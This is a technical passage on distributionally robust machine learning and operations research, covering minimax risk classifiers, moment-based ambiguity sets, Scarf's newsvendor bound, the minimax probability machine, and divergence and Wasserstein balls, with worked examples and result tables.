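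Up to this point ε has been zero. Suppose now that each cross-moment may lie anywhere within ε of its training value, and the adversary chooses where. The moments enter the dual only through the term −a·m, which is linear in m. The adversary does most damage by moving each moment by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, and this adds ε|a_j| to the learner's objective for each feature j. The new objective is

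training average of F(a·x) − θ(y)(a·x), plus ε · Σ|a_j|.

The added term is an L1 penalty, which statisticians use to prevent overfitting. Least squares with this penalty is the lasso. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the vector of moment errors, the penalty is ε times the Euclidean length of a, and squared loss gives a form of ridge regression. Penalizing the weights is thus equivalent to assuming that the moments are known only approximately.

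Suppose the learner in the toy problem knows only that E[yx] lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The objective becomes 0.5 − 0.15a for a up to 1. It is still minimized at a = 1, so the rule does not change, but the guaranteed error rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If the interval includes zero, the best weight is a = 0 and the rule guesses at random for every x. This is reasonable because the data no longer show whether x and y are correlated.

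People usually choose the size of a penalty by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. The interval interpretation suggests setting a separate penalty for each feature directly, based on how precisely the sample determines that feature's average. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* points out that features with poorly estimated averages then get small weights or none.

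### How well the maximum entropy machine does

Farnia and Tse compared it with an SVM and four other classifiers on six two-class problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. They split each dataset 1,000 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Dataset | Maximum entropy machine | SVM | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
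| adult | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| credit | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| kr-vs-kp | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| promoters | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| votes | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| hepatitis | 17 | 20 | 17 |

The method has the lowest error on four of the six datasets, counting ties, and beats the SVM on five. The SVM baseline looks weak in places. In the adult data, 76% of people belong to one class, so always predicting that class gives an error of 24%, barely worse than the SVM's 22%. On artificial data with 200 examples and 10,000 features, the two methods are nearly equal, with errors of 20.0% and 20.6% for the SVM. The training and test data came from the same source in all these tests, so the results show that the method is competitive as an ordinary classifier but not how it performs under distribution shift.

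Farnia and Tse also prove that learning from a sample instead of the true distribution raises the worst-case loss by at most a constant times 1/(ε√n). For the toy problem, with 1,000 examples, a margin of ε = 0.1 on E[yx] and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 3.6 million examples. The bound also grows as ε shrinks, although a learner with more data would want a smaller ε.

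### Letting the inputs vary

A training sample almost never has exactly the true input frequencies, so an uncertainty set that fixes the input frequencies to the sample's almost never contains the true distribution. If the inputs are photographs, for example, the set contains only distributions over the training photographs, and the minimax guarantee does not apply to the error on new ones. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2023) show in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* that learning with such a set is ERM with the minimax hinge loss and an L1 penalty. Its guarantees on new data are no better than those of other ERM methods.

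They drop the condition on the inputs. Their set contains every distribution over inputs and labels for which

|E[Φ_j(x, y)] − τ_j| ≤ λ_j for each feature j,

where Φ is the feature mapping, τ_j is the sample average of its j-th component and λ_j is the allowed margin. A classifier that attains the lowest worst-case error over this set is a minimax risk classifier (MRC).

One can build its dual from a simple inequality. Let h(y|x) be the probability that a rule answers y at input x, and suppose that numbers μ_j and ν satisfy

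h(y|x) ≥ Φ(x, y)·μ − ν for every x and y.

The rule's error probability at (x, y) is 1 − h(y|x), which is then at most 1 + ν − Φ(x, y)·μ. Averaging over any distribution gives an error rate of at most 1 + ν − E[Φ]·μ. For a distribution in the set, that bound is at most 1 + ν − τ·μ + Σ λ_j|μ_j|.

To get the lowest guarantee, the learner wants ν as small as possible. A rule h that satisfies the inequality exists if, at every input, the positive parts of Φ(x, y)·μ − ν add up to no more than 1 over the labels. The smallest ν that allows this is

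φ(μ) = max over inputs x and non-empty sets C of labels of ( Σ Φ(x, y)·μ − 1 ) / |C|,

where the sum runs over the labels y in C. The learner therefore minimises

1 − τ·μ + φ(μ) + Σ λ_j|μ_j|.

Mazuelas and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the minimum equals the minimax risk, so no argument could give a better guarantee. If the input frequencies were fixed, an average over the training inputs would replace the maximum over x, and nothing else would change.

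The toy problem has a single feature, yx. The function φ(μ) is −1/2 for μ between −1/2 and 1/2, and |μ| − 1 outside that range. The objective falls as 0.5 − 0.4μ until it reaches its minimum of 0.30 at μ = 1/2, then rises as 0.6μ. The solution is the same rule as before, with the same guarantee. Allowing a margin of 0.1 on the moment adds 0.1 × 1/2, which again gives 0.35.

Under log loss, it does matter whether the adversary can change the input distribution. With a third of the inputs at x = 0, logistic regression gives the label that agrees with x a probability of 0.8 at x = −1 and x = +1, and guarantees an expected loss of 0.565 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the adversary can change the input distribution, it removes x = 0. The label must then agree with x 70% of the time to keep E[yx] at 0.4, and the greatest conditional entropy is 0.611 nats. The MRC therefore gives that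 label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8.

Each predictor does better in the situation it is designed for. On the training distribution, the MRC has an expected loss of 0.582, against 0.565 for logistic regression. If the inputs at x = 0 disappear and the moment stays at 0.4, logistic regression has a loss of 0.639, well above its supposed ceiling, while the MRC has a loss of 0.611.

### Confidence intervals and risk bounds

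The guarantee depends on margins λ wide enough for the set to contain the true distribution. If every feature lies between −C and C, and there are m of them, Mazuelas and colleagues show that

λ = C · √( 2 log(2m/δ) / n )

is enough for all the true averages to lie within their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. For the single moment of the toy problem, with 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires about 740 examples. This is the margin that gave a guarantee of 0.35. The number of features matters little, since going from one feature to 1,000 widens each interval by only about 70%. They also give formulas that use the sample variance, which can be much tighter, and formulas for features that the learner chooses after seeing the data.

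The minimum of the training objective is the upper bound on the error rate, so training also produces this bound. A second optimisation, with the inequality reversed, gives a lower bound. In the toy problem with the moment between 0.3 and 0.5, the rule's error lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

Let R_Φ be the minimax risk for someone who knows the true averages exactly. With the margins above, the MRC's error rate is at most

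R_Φ + 2 Σ λ_j|μ_j|,

where μ now holds the ideal weights for those true averages. Since λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, four times as much data halves the excess. Mazuelas and colleagues contrast this with the 1/(ε√n) of Farnia and Tse. The error ε in a sample average is itself usually about 1/√n, so a learner who sets ε to match finds that the older bound does not shrink at all.

More data does not reduce R_Φ. In the toy problem it is 0.30, although the best rule has an error of 0.17 on the training distribution, because the average E[yx] contains no information about the labels at x = 0. Adding the average label as a second constraint does not help, since the adversary can meet both constraints and still leave the labels at x = 0 evenly split. If the features record how often each combination of x and y occurs, the set contains only the training distribution and the guarantee falls to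 0.17. The features therefore limit what the learner can achieve. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that if the learner keeps adding random features of a sufficiently rich type as the sample grows, and narrows the intervals slowly enough, its error tends to the lowest possible, whatever the distribution.

Many users will not want a classifier that answers at random. They can use its most probable answer instead, which at most doubles the error rate, because whenever this version errs, the randomised one had at least an even chance of erring. The worst-case error can actually double. If the rule always answers +1 at x = 0, an adversary can put 60% of the inputs there, all labelled −1, and make the labels of the other 40% agree with x. The moment is still 0.4 and the error is 0.60.

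### The bounds in practice

Mazuelas and colleagues ran experiments on 12 UCI datasets with 500 random frequencies, each of which gave two features of the input. On ten of the datasets they compared ways of choosing the kernel scale. An SVM tuned by cross-validation had an average error of 0.171, the deterministic MRC 0.174 and the randomised MRC 0.197. The MRCs used the scale with the lowest upper bound, which takes one optimisation per candidate instead of the ten needed for cross-validation. So in ordinary use the deterministic version does about as well as an SVM, and the randomised version has a slightly higher error in exchange for its guarantee.

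Their bounds differed from the measured error by around 0.05 for randomised MRCs and 0.1 for deterministic ones. However, these experiments used margins of 0.3 standard errors. An interval that narrow contains the true average of a single feature only about 24% of the time, and the chance that hundreds of such intervals all contain their true averages is far smaller. The bounds are good estimates of the error rate, but they lack the theory's probability guarantee. They are not wildly wrong because, when a true average falls outside its interval, the bound needs to increase by only |μ_j| times the distance outside. Mazuelas and colleagues recommend narrow intervals for learning and separate wide ones for guarantees. On two larger datasets, with 1,000 training examples each, they found that the wide intervals still gave informative bounds.

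Training has also been difficult in practice, because the dual takes a maximum over inputs where ERM takes an average. The usual method of updating the weights from a few examples at a time therefore does not work. Written as a linear programme, the dual has one constraint for each combination of a training input and a non-empty set of labels, which is 1,023 constraints per input for ten classes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

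Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, use the fact that very few of the constraints affect the solution. Their algorithm solves the problem for a small selection of constraints and features, adds at most 400 of each, choosing those with the largest violations in the current solution, and repeats. To find the worst set of labels for an input, it sorts the labels by score and adds them one by one as long as the value rises, instead of checking every set.

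| Dataset | Classes | Fastest earlier MRC method (seconds) | New algorithm (seconds) | Test error | Worst-case error | SVM test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulsar | 2 | 70 | 7 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| cats vs dogs | 2 | 200 | 29 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| real_sim | 2 | 57,000 | 19,000 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 180,000 | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 120,000 | 4,200 | 0.17 | 0.57 | none |
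| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 100 | none | 97,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 | none |

"None" means that the method did not finish within the limits on time and memory. The speed-up is large, with digit recognition taking 42 minutes instead of 50 hours. Accuracy is mixed, and on real_sim, a collection of text documents, the error is more than three times that of the SVM. The worst-case errors are also much looser than in the small experiments. A guaranteed error of at most 0.41 is of little use for a digit classifier that errs 5% of the time. These runs used margins of 0.01 standard deviations, which for MNIST is between two and three standard errors, much more cautious than 0.3 standard errors. The bound must also cover many distributions that satisfy the constraints but look nothing like handwritten digits.

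### Minimax training for neural networks

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, return to sets with fixed input frequencies, this time the true ones instead of the sample's. The objective is then an average again, and standard neural network training can estimate it from small batches of examples. They use a family of losses between 0-1 and log loss,

β · (1 − q^(1/β)),

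where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. At β = 1 this is the error probability of a randomised classifier, and as β grows it approaches log loss. A small β makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, because one confidently "wrong" answer cannot produce a huge loss.

Earlier methods used the softmax for every β to turn the network's scores into probabilities, which makes the loss non-convex in the scores and training prone to stalling. The minimax derivation gives a different formula for each β and a convex loss. The formula generally has no closed form, but the algorithm finds its one unknown number by bisection.

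The derivation also gives the adversary's distribution explicitly. For β above 1, the adversary's probability for each label is proportional to the classifier's probability raised to the power (β − 1)/β. For example, with two classes and β = 2, if the classifier assigns a label probability 0.9, the adversary assigns it 0.75. Training pushes the scores towards the observed labels and away from the adversary's predictions.

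The networks were trained with a share of the labels replaced by random ones and tested on correct labels, so the training and test distributions differed by a form of concept shift. With 40% of labels corrupted on CIFAR-100, the new method reached 52.7% accuracy, against 51.4% for the earlier version and 42.3% for log loss. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the earlier version was slightly more accurate (89.7% against 88.7%), but the new method's probabilities were much closer to the observed frequencies (calibration error of 2.5% against 8.6%). With clean labels, all three methods had nearly the same accuracy.

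These gains come more from the shape of the loss than from protection against a set of distributions. The experiments used margins of 0.00001 standard deviations, hundreds of times narrower than the sampling error, so the proven upper bound on the error does not apply to these networks in practice.

### Which shifts the guarantee covers

None of these guarantees covers a test distribution whose averages differ from those of the training distribution. On the test mix in the toy problem, the moment is 0.12 instead of 0.4, so the 0-1 rule has an error of (1 − 0.12)/2 = 0.44. This exceeds both the guaranteed 0.30 and the 0.35 that allowed for sampling error. The expected log losses also exceed their bounds, at 0.655 against 0.565 for logistic regression and 0.660 against 0.611 for the log-loss MRC.

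By the earlier inequality, the error of an MRC is at most 1 + φ(μ) − E[Φ]·μ under any distribution, inside the uncertainty set or not. For the toy rule, the error is exactly (1 − E[yx])/2, so the bound of 0.30 holds if and only if E[yx] at deployment is at least 0.4, and the bound of 0.35 holds if and only if it is at least 0.3.

The bounds allow any change in the labels at x = 0. Under covariate shift, the 0.30 bound holds as long as no more than a third of the inputs are at x = 0, and the 0.35 bound as long as no more than half are. Under label shift, the 0.30 bound holds if the share of +1 labels does not rise above its training value of 0.63, and the 0.35 bound holds for any share. The learner also doesn't need to know which kind of shift occurred. When the unlabelled inputs arrived in proportions 0.14, 0.45 and 0.41, covariate shift and label shift explained them equally well. The moment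 is 0.327 under both explanations, so the error is 0.336 and the 0.35 bound holds.

The main test mix lies outside all of these limits. Since yx is zero at x = 0 and never exceeds 1, its test average is at most the share of test inputs where x is not 0, which is 0.2. A learner who sees the test inputs therefore knows, without any test labels, that the training moment no longer applies and that the rule's error is at least 0.40. Restoring the guarantee requires an estimate of the moment under the test distribution, and reweighted training data can provide one only where the training and test inputs overlap.

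## Guarding against every distribution with a given mean and covariance

The classifiers in the previous section use averages that link inputs to labels. Operations research, the study of practical decisions such as how much to stock, adopted moment constraints earlier and usually applies them to the mean and variance of the uncertain quantity itself.

### Scarf's inventory problem

In Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), a merchant must order stock before learning the demand. Suppose every unsold unit costs 1, every unit of unmet demand costs 4, and the merchant knows only that demand D has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. One inequality gives a guarantee for an order of 115 units:

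max(D − 115, 0) ≤ (D − 90)²/100.

The inequality holds for every D because the right-hand side is never negative and exceeds D − 115 by (D − 140)²/100. The expected value of the right-hand side depends only on the mean and variance, and equals (20² + 10²)/100 = 5, so expected unmet demand is at most 5 units. Expected leftover stock exceeds expected unmet demand by 15 units, because the order exceeds mean demand by 15, so it is at most 20 units. The expected cost is therefore at most 20 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 40.

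The distribution that reaches this bound has demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, the two values at which the inequality becomes an equality. Under this distribution, every order from 90 to 140 has an expected cost of 40, and any other order has a higher one. No order can therefore guarantee an expected cost below 40, so 115 is the minimax choice. The two-point distribution has the greatest generalised entropy for the merchant's loss.

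With a cost of h per unsold unit and b per missing unit, the minimax order is

μ + σ(b − h) / (2√(bh)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and the guaranteed cost is σ√(bh).

In this example, the caution adds little to the average cost if demand is normally distributed. The best order is then 116.8, which costs 28.0 on average, while the minimax order of 115 costs 28.1. According to *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018), Scarf noticed that his orders were very close to those from a normal approximation when b/(b + h) was between 0.05 and 0.95. Above that range his orders are larger. If a missing unit costs 99 times as much as an unsold one, the minimax order is 198 and the normal order is 147.

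### Markov and Chebyshev sets

Kuhn and colleagues name two ambiguity sets after classical inequalities. A Markov ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean. A Chebyshev ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each component and how each pair varies together. Either definition can also fix the support, the region in which all outcomes must lie.

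By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ is at least τ with probability at most μ/τ. A merchant who knows only that mean demand is 100 must therefore allow for up to a 25% chance that demand reaches 400. For a Chebyshev set, which fixes both the mean and the covariance, Marshall and Olkin's 1960 bound implies that a quantity is Δ or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + Δ²). If the merchant also knows that the standard deviation is 20, a demand of 400 is 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound falls to 0.4%.

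Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, point out that if the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, the variance is irrelevant because every distribution with the same mean gives the same expected loss. One can then replace the unknown value with its mean.

### Turning the worst case into a convex programme

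The merchant's inequality is an instance of a general method. Take a decision x and a loss ℓ(x, z) that depends on an uncertain vector z, and look for a quadratic function

q(z) = λ₀ + λ·z + zᵀΛz

that is at least as large as the loss at every z. Its expected value depends only on the mean and covariance, so it bounds the expected loss for every distribution in the Chebyshev set. The dual problem is to find the quadratic with the smallest expected value. Under mild conditions this smallest value equals the worst-case expected loss.

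Requiring q to lie above the loss everywhere imposes infinitely many inequalities. If the loss is the largest of several linear pieces, as the merchant's is, they reduce to a few matrix conditions. The quadratic lies above the piece c·z + d everywhere exactly when the matrix

[ Λ, (λ − c)/2 ; (λ − c)ᵀ/2, λ₀ − d ]

has no negative eigenvalue. With one such condition per piece, the problem is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. The software can choose the decision and the quadratic together.

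In practice the mean and covariance are themselves estimates. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore allowed both to vary. Given a sample mean m and a sample covariance matrix S, their set contains every distribution that satisfies

(E[Z] − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E[Z] − m) ≤ γ₁ and E[(Z − m)(Z − m)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂S.

The first condition keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the sample mean. The second limits the spread around m, in every direction, to γ₂ times the spread in the sample. γ₁ and γ₂ can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. For a single quantity with sample mean 0 and variance 1, setting γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.1 raises the highest possible probability of a value of 2 or more from 0.20 to 0.23. Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the name "distributionally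 robust optimization" to Delage and Ye.

Semidefinite programmes become slow to solve as the number of dimensions grows. In *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints*, Thilakasiri and Boob (2026) instead update the decision, the multipliers and the current worst case together in small gradient steps. For smooth convex problems, their bound on the remaining error after K steps is proportional to 1/K. They tested the method on a moment-based learning problem with the Mushroom dataset.

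### The minimax probability machine

Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the same bound to build a classifier in *Minimax Probability Machine*. They assume the learner knows only the mean and covariance of the inputs within each class, m₊ and S₊ for label +1 and m₋ and S₋ for label −1. The learner chooses weights a and a threshold b, and predicts +1 when a·x ≥ b.

Within class +1, the score a·x has mean a·m₊ and standard deviation s₊ = √(aᵀS₊a). If the threshold lies κ standard deviations below that mean, the Marshall and Olkin bound limits the error rate in this class to 1/(1 + κ²). The same holds for class −1 if the threshold lies κ standard deviations above its mean. The learner wants to minimise the larger of the two error rates, so it puts the threshold at the same distance κ from both means:

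a·m₊ − κs₊ = b = a·m₋ + κs₋, which gives κ = a·(m₊ − m₋) / (s₊ + s₋).

Multiplying a by a positive number does not change κ, so one can fix the numerator at 1. The task is then to

minimise √(aᵀS₊a) + √(aᵀS₋a) subject to a·(m₊ − m₋) = 1.

This is a second-order cone programme, a convex problem that takes about as much computation as training an SVM. Its solution gives the largest κ and a worst-case error of 1/(1 + κ²) in each class. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) also shows how to allow for errors in the estimated means and covariances.

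In the toy problem, x has mean 0.316 and standard deviation 0.653 in class +1, and mean −0.545 and standard deviation 0.782 in class −1. This gives κ = 0.60 and a threshold of −0.08, so the classifier predicts −1 at x = −1 and +1 at the other two points, which is the best possible rule. The cross-moment classifiers predicted each class with probability 1/2 at x = 0, whereas this one uses the class variances, which help to show how often each class produces that input.

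However, the guarantee is useless because the worst-case error is 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.735, worse than tossing a coin. The actual error rates are only 0.105 in class +1 and 0.273 in class −1.

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on five small datasets, splitting each 50 times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. They also used a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries by making the rule linear in many derived features. The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates in percent.

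| Dataset | Linear: worst case | Linear: test | Linear SVM | Kernel: worst case | Kernel: test | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 19.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer | 15.6 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ionosphere | 36.7 | 14.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 68.8 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 67.0 | 25.4 | 24.7 |
| Sonar | 37.6 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 12.9 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

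The classifier is about as accurate as an SVM, and its measured error was below the worst-case bound every time. The kernel bounds are much tighter on some datasets, but they treat the covariances as exact, even though these are estimated from few examples in a very large feature space. Lanckriet and colleagues left open the effect of such estimates.

*Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (2019) trains a neural network end to end on the same objective. Extending the method to more than two classes is harder. *An extension of a minimax approach to multiple classification* reports no efficient algorithm for the exact problem and instead minimises the worst error between any pair of classes. This pairwise error can be lower than the true worst-case error, so it no longer guarantees an upper limit on the error.

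One could also limit the number of features the rule uses, which would turn the cone programme into a mixed-integer one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe solvers that handle such limits for sparse regression with up to 100,000 features.

### The worst distribution is not the maximum-entropy one

For a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, the chance of a value of 2 or more is at most 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. The distribution that reaches this bound puts probability 0.2 on the value 2 and 0.8 on −0.5. The Gaussian, which has the greatest Shannon entropy of all distributions with this mean and variance, gives the same event a probability of 0.023. If a flood wall stands two standard deviations above the average yearly peak, the worst-case distribution implies a flood every 5 years on average, and the Gaussian implies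 one every 44 years.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the maximum-entropy distribution is Nature's best choice, because that result uses a different entropy for each loss, and Shannon entropy is the one for log loss. If a forecaster announces the standard Gaussian density, the log loss at outcome z is 0.919 + z²/2. Its expected value is 1.419 for every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, including the two-point one, so Nature cannot raise it.

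In the flood problem, the loss is 1 if z is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The wall's height is fixed, so the builder has nothing to choose, and the generalised entropy of a distribution is its probability of a flood. The two-point distribution maximises this probability, so the flood probability calculated from a Gaussian forecast is not a safe estimate, even though the Gaussian is a safe forecast under log loss.

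The choice between the two distributions need not affect the decision. Lanckriet and colleagues show that their machine finds the best hyperplane if both classes are Gaussian, because the error rate falls as κ rises with or without the Gaussian assumption. Only the predicted error differs, and at κ = 2 it is 0.023 with the assumption and 0.2 without it.

### Are such extreme distributions plausible?

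Real demand is unlikely to take only the values 90 and 140. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* quotes Wang, Glynn and Ye, who complain that "the worst-case distribution for a decision is often unrealistic" and cite Scarf's result as their example.

A strange worst case can still lead to a sensible decision. Scarf's two points move whenever the costs change, but his formula gives the same orders, at every ratio of costs, as a merchant would place who believed in one smooth distribution with

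P(D ≤ d) = ½ · (1 + (d − μ) / √((d − μ)² + σ²)).

This is a rescaled Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. It has a single peak and heavy tails, so the minimax merchant acts as if very large orders were a real possibility.

The objection is stronger against the guarantees. If the learner knows more about the distribution, using that knowledge to narrow the set can lower the bound considerably. The table gives the greatest chance that a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is 2 or more.

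| Further knowledge | Greatest chance | Distribution that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | −0.5 or 2 |
| Symmetric | 0.125 | −2, 0 or 2 |
| Third and fourth moments of 0 and 3, as for a Gaussian | 0.105 | −1.55, 0.22 or 2 |
| Symmetric with a single peak at 0 | 0.056 | 0 with probability 2/3, otherwise uniform from −3 to 3 |
| Gaussian | 0.023 | Gaussian |

*Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (2010) compares the minimax probability machine's constraint across several families of distributions, from arbitrary to Gaussian. But a distribution's shape is harder to establish from data than its mean, and estimating higher moments takes much larger samples because a few extreme values dominate the estimates.

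Limits on the support can help even more. In the toy problem, x takes only three values, so the mean and variance determine their probabilities. Adding this limit leaves a single distribution for each class and lowers the guaranteed error from 0.735 to 0.273. The guarantee covers each class separately, so it holds for any class proportions and therefore under label shift. It can fail under covariate shift, which changes the distribution of inputs within each class. On the main test mix, the error in class −1 rises to 0.56. In the flood problem, a limit on the support makes no difference unless it excludes −0.5 or 2.

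When the exact limits are unknown, *Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim, 2014) lets the user specify regions that must contain a given share of the probability, along with conditions on the mean.

A Chebyshev set can also be too narrow, because some demand has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. For such demand, *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) replaces the variance with a moment of order between 1 and 2, and the worst-case distribution again has two points.

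Another remedy is to combine moments with other evidence. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of a lender with its own loan records and noisy aggregate statistics from a credit bureau. Each source defines an ambiguity set, and the lender needs to guard only against distributions that belong to every set. This removes many implausible cases, but finding the exact worst case is hard, and for some types of set even deciding whether the sets share any distribution is NP-hard. Their approximation instead solves linked worst-case problems, one for each set. When they trained a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, the approximation roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with using one set alone.

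## Guarding against every distribution near the training data

With a moment set, the user must choose which averages to keep, and more data cannot fix a poor choice. In the toy problem, keeping only E[yx] leaves the guaranteed error at 0.30 however large the sample. The user can instead guard against every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. These distributions form a ball, usually centred on the empirical distribution, which gives each training example probability 1/n. A larger radius makes the learner more cautious. The user selects no features, and as the radius shrinks the toy learner recovers the best rule, which has an error of 1/6.

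Guarding against every distribution near the training data requires a definition of "near". *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes in the probabilities of the same outcomes from changes in the outcomes themselves. Divergence balls cover the first kind of change and Wasserstein balls cover the second.

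### Reweighting the training examples

In a divergence ball, the adversary multiplies the probability of each example by a weight w of its choice. The weights cannot be negative, they must average 1, and the radius limits how unequal they can be. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this by

KL(Q, P) = E_P[w log w] = E_Q[log w],

where P is the training distribution and Q the reweighted one. It is zero only when every weight is 1.

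The worst case over a KL ball has a simple formula. Choose a number γ > 0 and let P_γ be the distribution that weights each example in proportion to exp(ℓ/γ), where ℓ is its loss. Since KL(Q, P_γ) cannot be negative, writing it out gives

KL(Q, P) − E_Q[ℓ]/γ + log E_P[exp(ℓ/γ)] ≥ 0.

Every Q within radius r of P therefore satisfies

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ γr + γ log E_P[exp(ℓ/γ)].

Kuhn and colleagues credit the underlying formula to Donsker and Varadhan. Minimising the right-hand side over γ gives exactly the worst-case loss, because at the minimising γ the adversary can choose Q = P_γ and reach the bound. The learner thus minimises an exponential average of the losses, which gives large losses much more weight than an ordinary average does.

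In the toy problem, a radius of 0.082 raises the error of the best rule from 1/6 to 1/3. The best γ is 1.09, and the adversary doubles the probability of every mistake and multiplies that of every correct answer by 0.8.

A simpler limit is a cap on the weights. If no weight may exceed 1/α, the adversary gives weight 1/α to the share α of the data with the highest losses and drops the rest. The worst case is then the average loss over that share, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe this as deleting low-loss data. They contrast it with total variation balls, which limit how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. With a limit of ε, the adversary deletes the share ε with the lowest losses and moves that probability to wherever the loss is greatest, even a point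 absent from the training data.

### A penalty on variance

The chi-squared divergence limits the average of ½(w − 1)². Its worst case follows from one inequality. Because the weights average 1,

E_P[wℓ] = E_P[ℓ] + E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − E_P[ℓ])],

and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the last term is at most the product of the standard deviations of w and ℓ. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, set the radius to ρ/n, which gives a worst-case loss of

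average loss + √(2ρ/n) · (standard deviation of the loss).

This is exact if the weights that attain it, which increase linearly with the loss, are all nonnegative. Otherwise, it is an upper bound.

With ρ = 1.92 the added term is 1.96 standard errors, so the learner minimises the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk. For the best toy rule and 1,000 examples, that upper end is 0.19, compared with a risk of 0.167.

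Adding the standard deviation directly to the objective generally makes it non-convex, even for a loss as simple as |θ − X|, so a search can stop at a poor solution. When the loss is convex, the worst case over the ball is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex too. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if some predictor has both low risk and low variance, the excess risk of the robust solution shrinks roughly like 1/n. They give an example where it falls like (log n)/n while ERM's falls only like 1/√n. However, the robust solution has a bias of order √(ρ/n), which matters in classical problems where ERM is already as precise as possible. In their classification experiments, the method improved performance on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones.

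A radius that shrinks like 1/n protects only against sampling error. Protecting against a change in distribution between training and use requires a radius that stays fixed as data accumulate, and samples from the training distribution cannot determine how large it should be.

### Moving the training examples

Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball gives zero probability to any point that has zero probability under the ball's centre, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. In Ben-David's example, the training data occupy the odd-numbered points and the test data the even-numbered ones, so no KL ball around the training distribution contains the test distribution, however large its radius.

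A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move the examples. Its radius ε limits the total cost, counted as probability times distance and summed over all moves. To find the worst case, let λ ≥ 0 be a price per unit of cost. Whatever the adversary does within its budget, its expected loss is at most

λε + (1/n) Σ max over z of { ℓ(z) − λ·d(z, zᵢ) },

where d is the distance and zᵢ the i-th training example. Each example moves to wherever the gain in loss most exceeds the price of getting there. Under mild conditions the smallest value over λ equals the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that the problem often reduces to a finite convex programme, and in many cases to a linear one, which solvers handle well. Earlier approaches relied on global optimisation, which quickly became too slow.

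For linear classifiers the formula simplifies further. Suppose the adversary can move inputs but not labels, and the loss is the hinge loss or the logistic loss, which change by at most one unit per unit of the margin y(a·x). Moving x by a distance d then raises the loss by at most d times ‖a‖, a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the distance. If λ is at least ‖a‖, no move pays and every example stays put. If λ is smaller, some example can gain without limit by moving ever further away. The best price is therefore ‖a‖, and the worst case is

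average loss + ε‖a‖.

For Euclidean distance, ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of a. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, ‖a‖ is Σ|a_j|, the L1 penalty.

For the log loss, this is the same objective that came from fixing the input frequencies and allowing each cross-moment a margin of ε. The earlier set of distributions keeps the inputs and changes the labels, while this one keeps the labels and moves the inputs. The same logistic regression, with the same penalty, guarantees the same loss over both sets.

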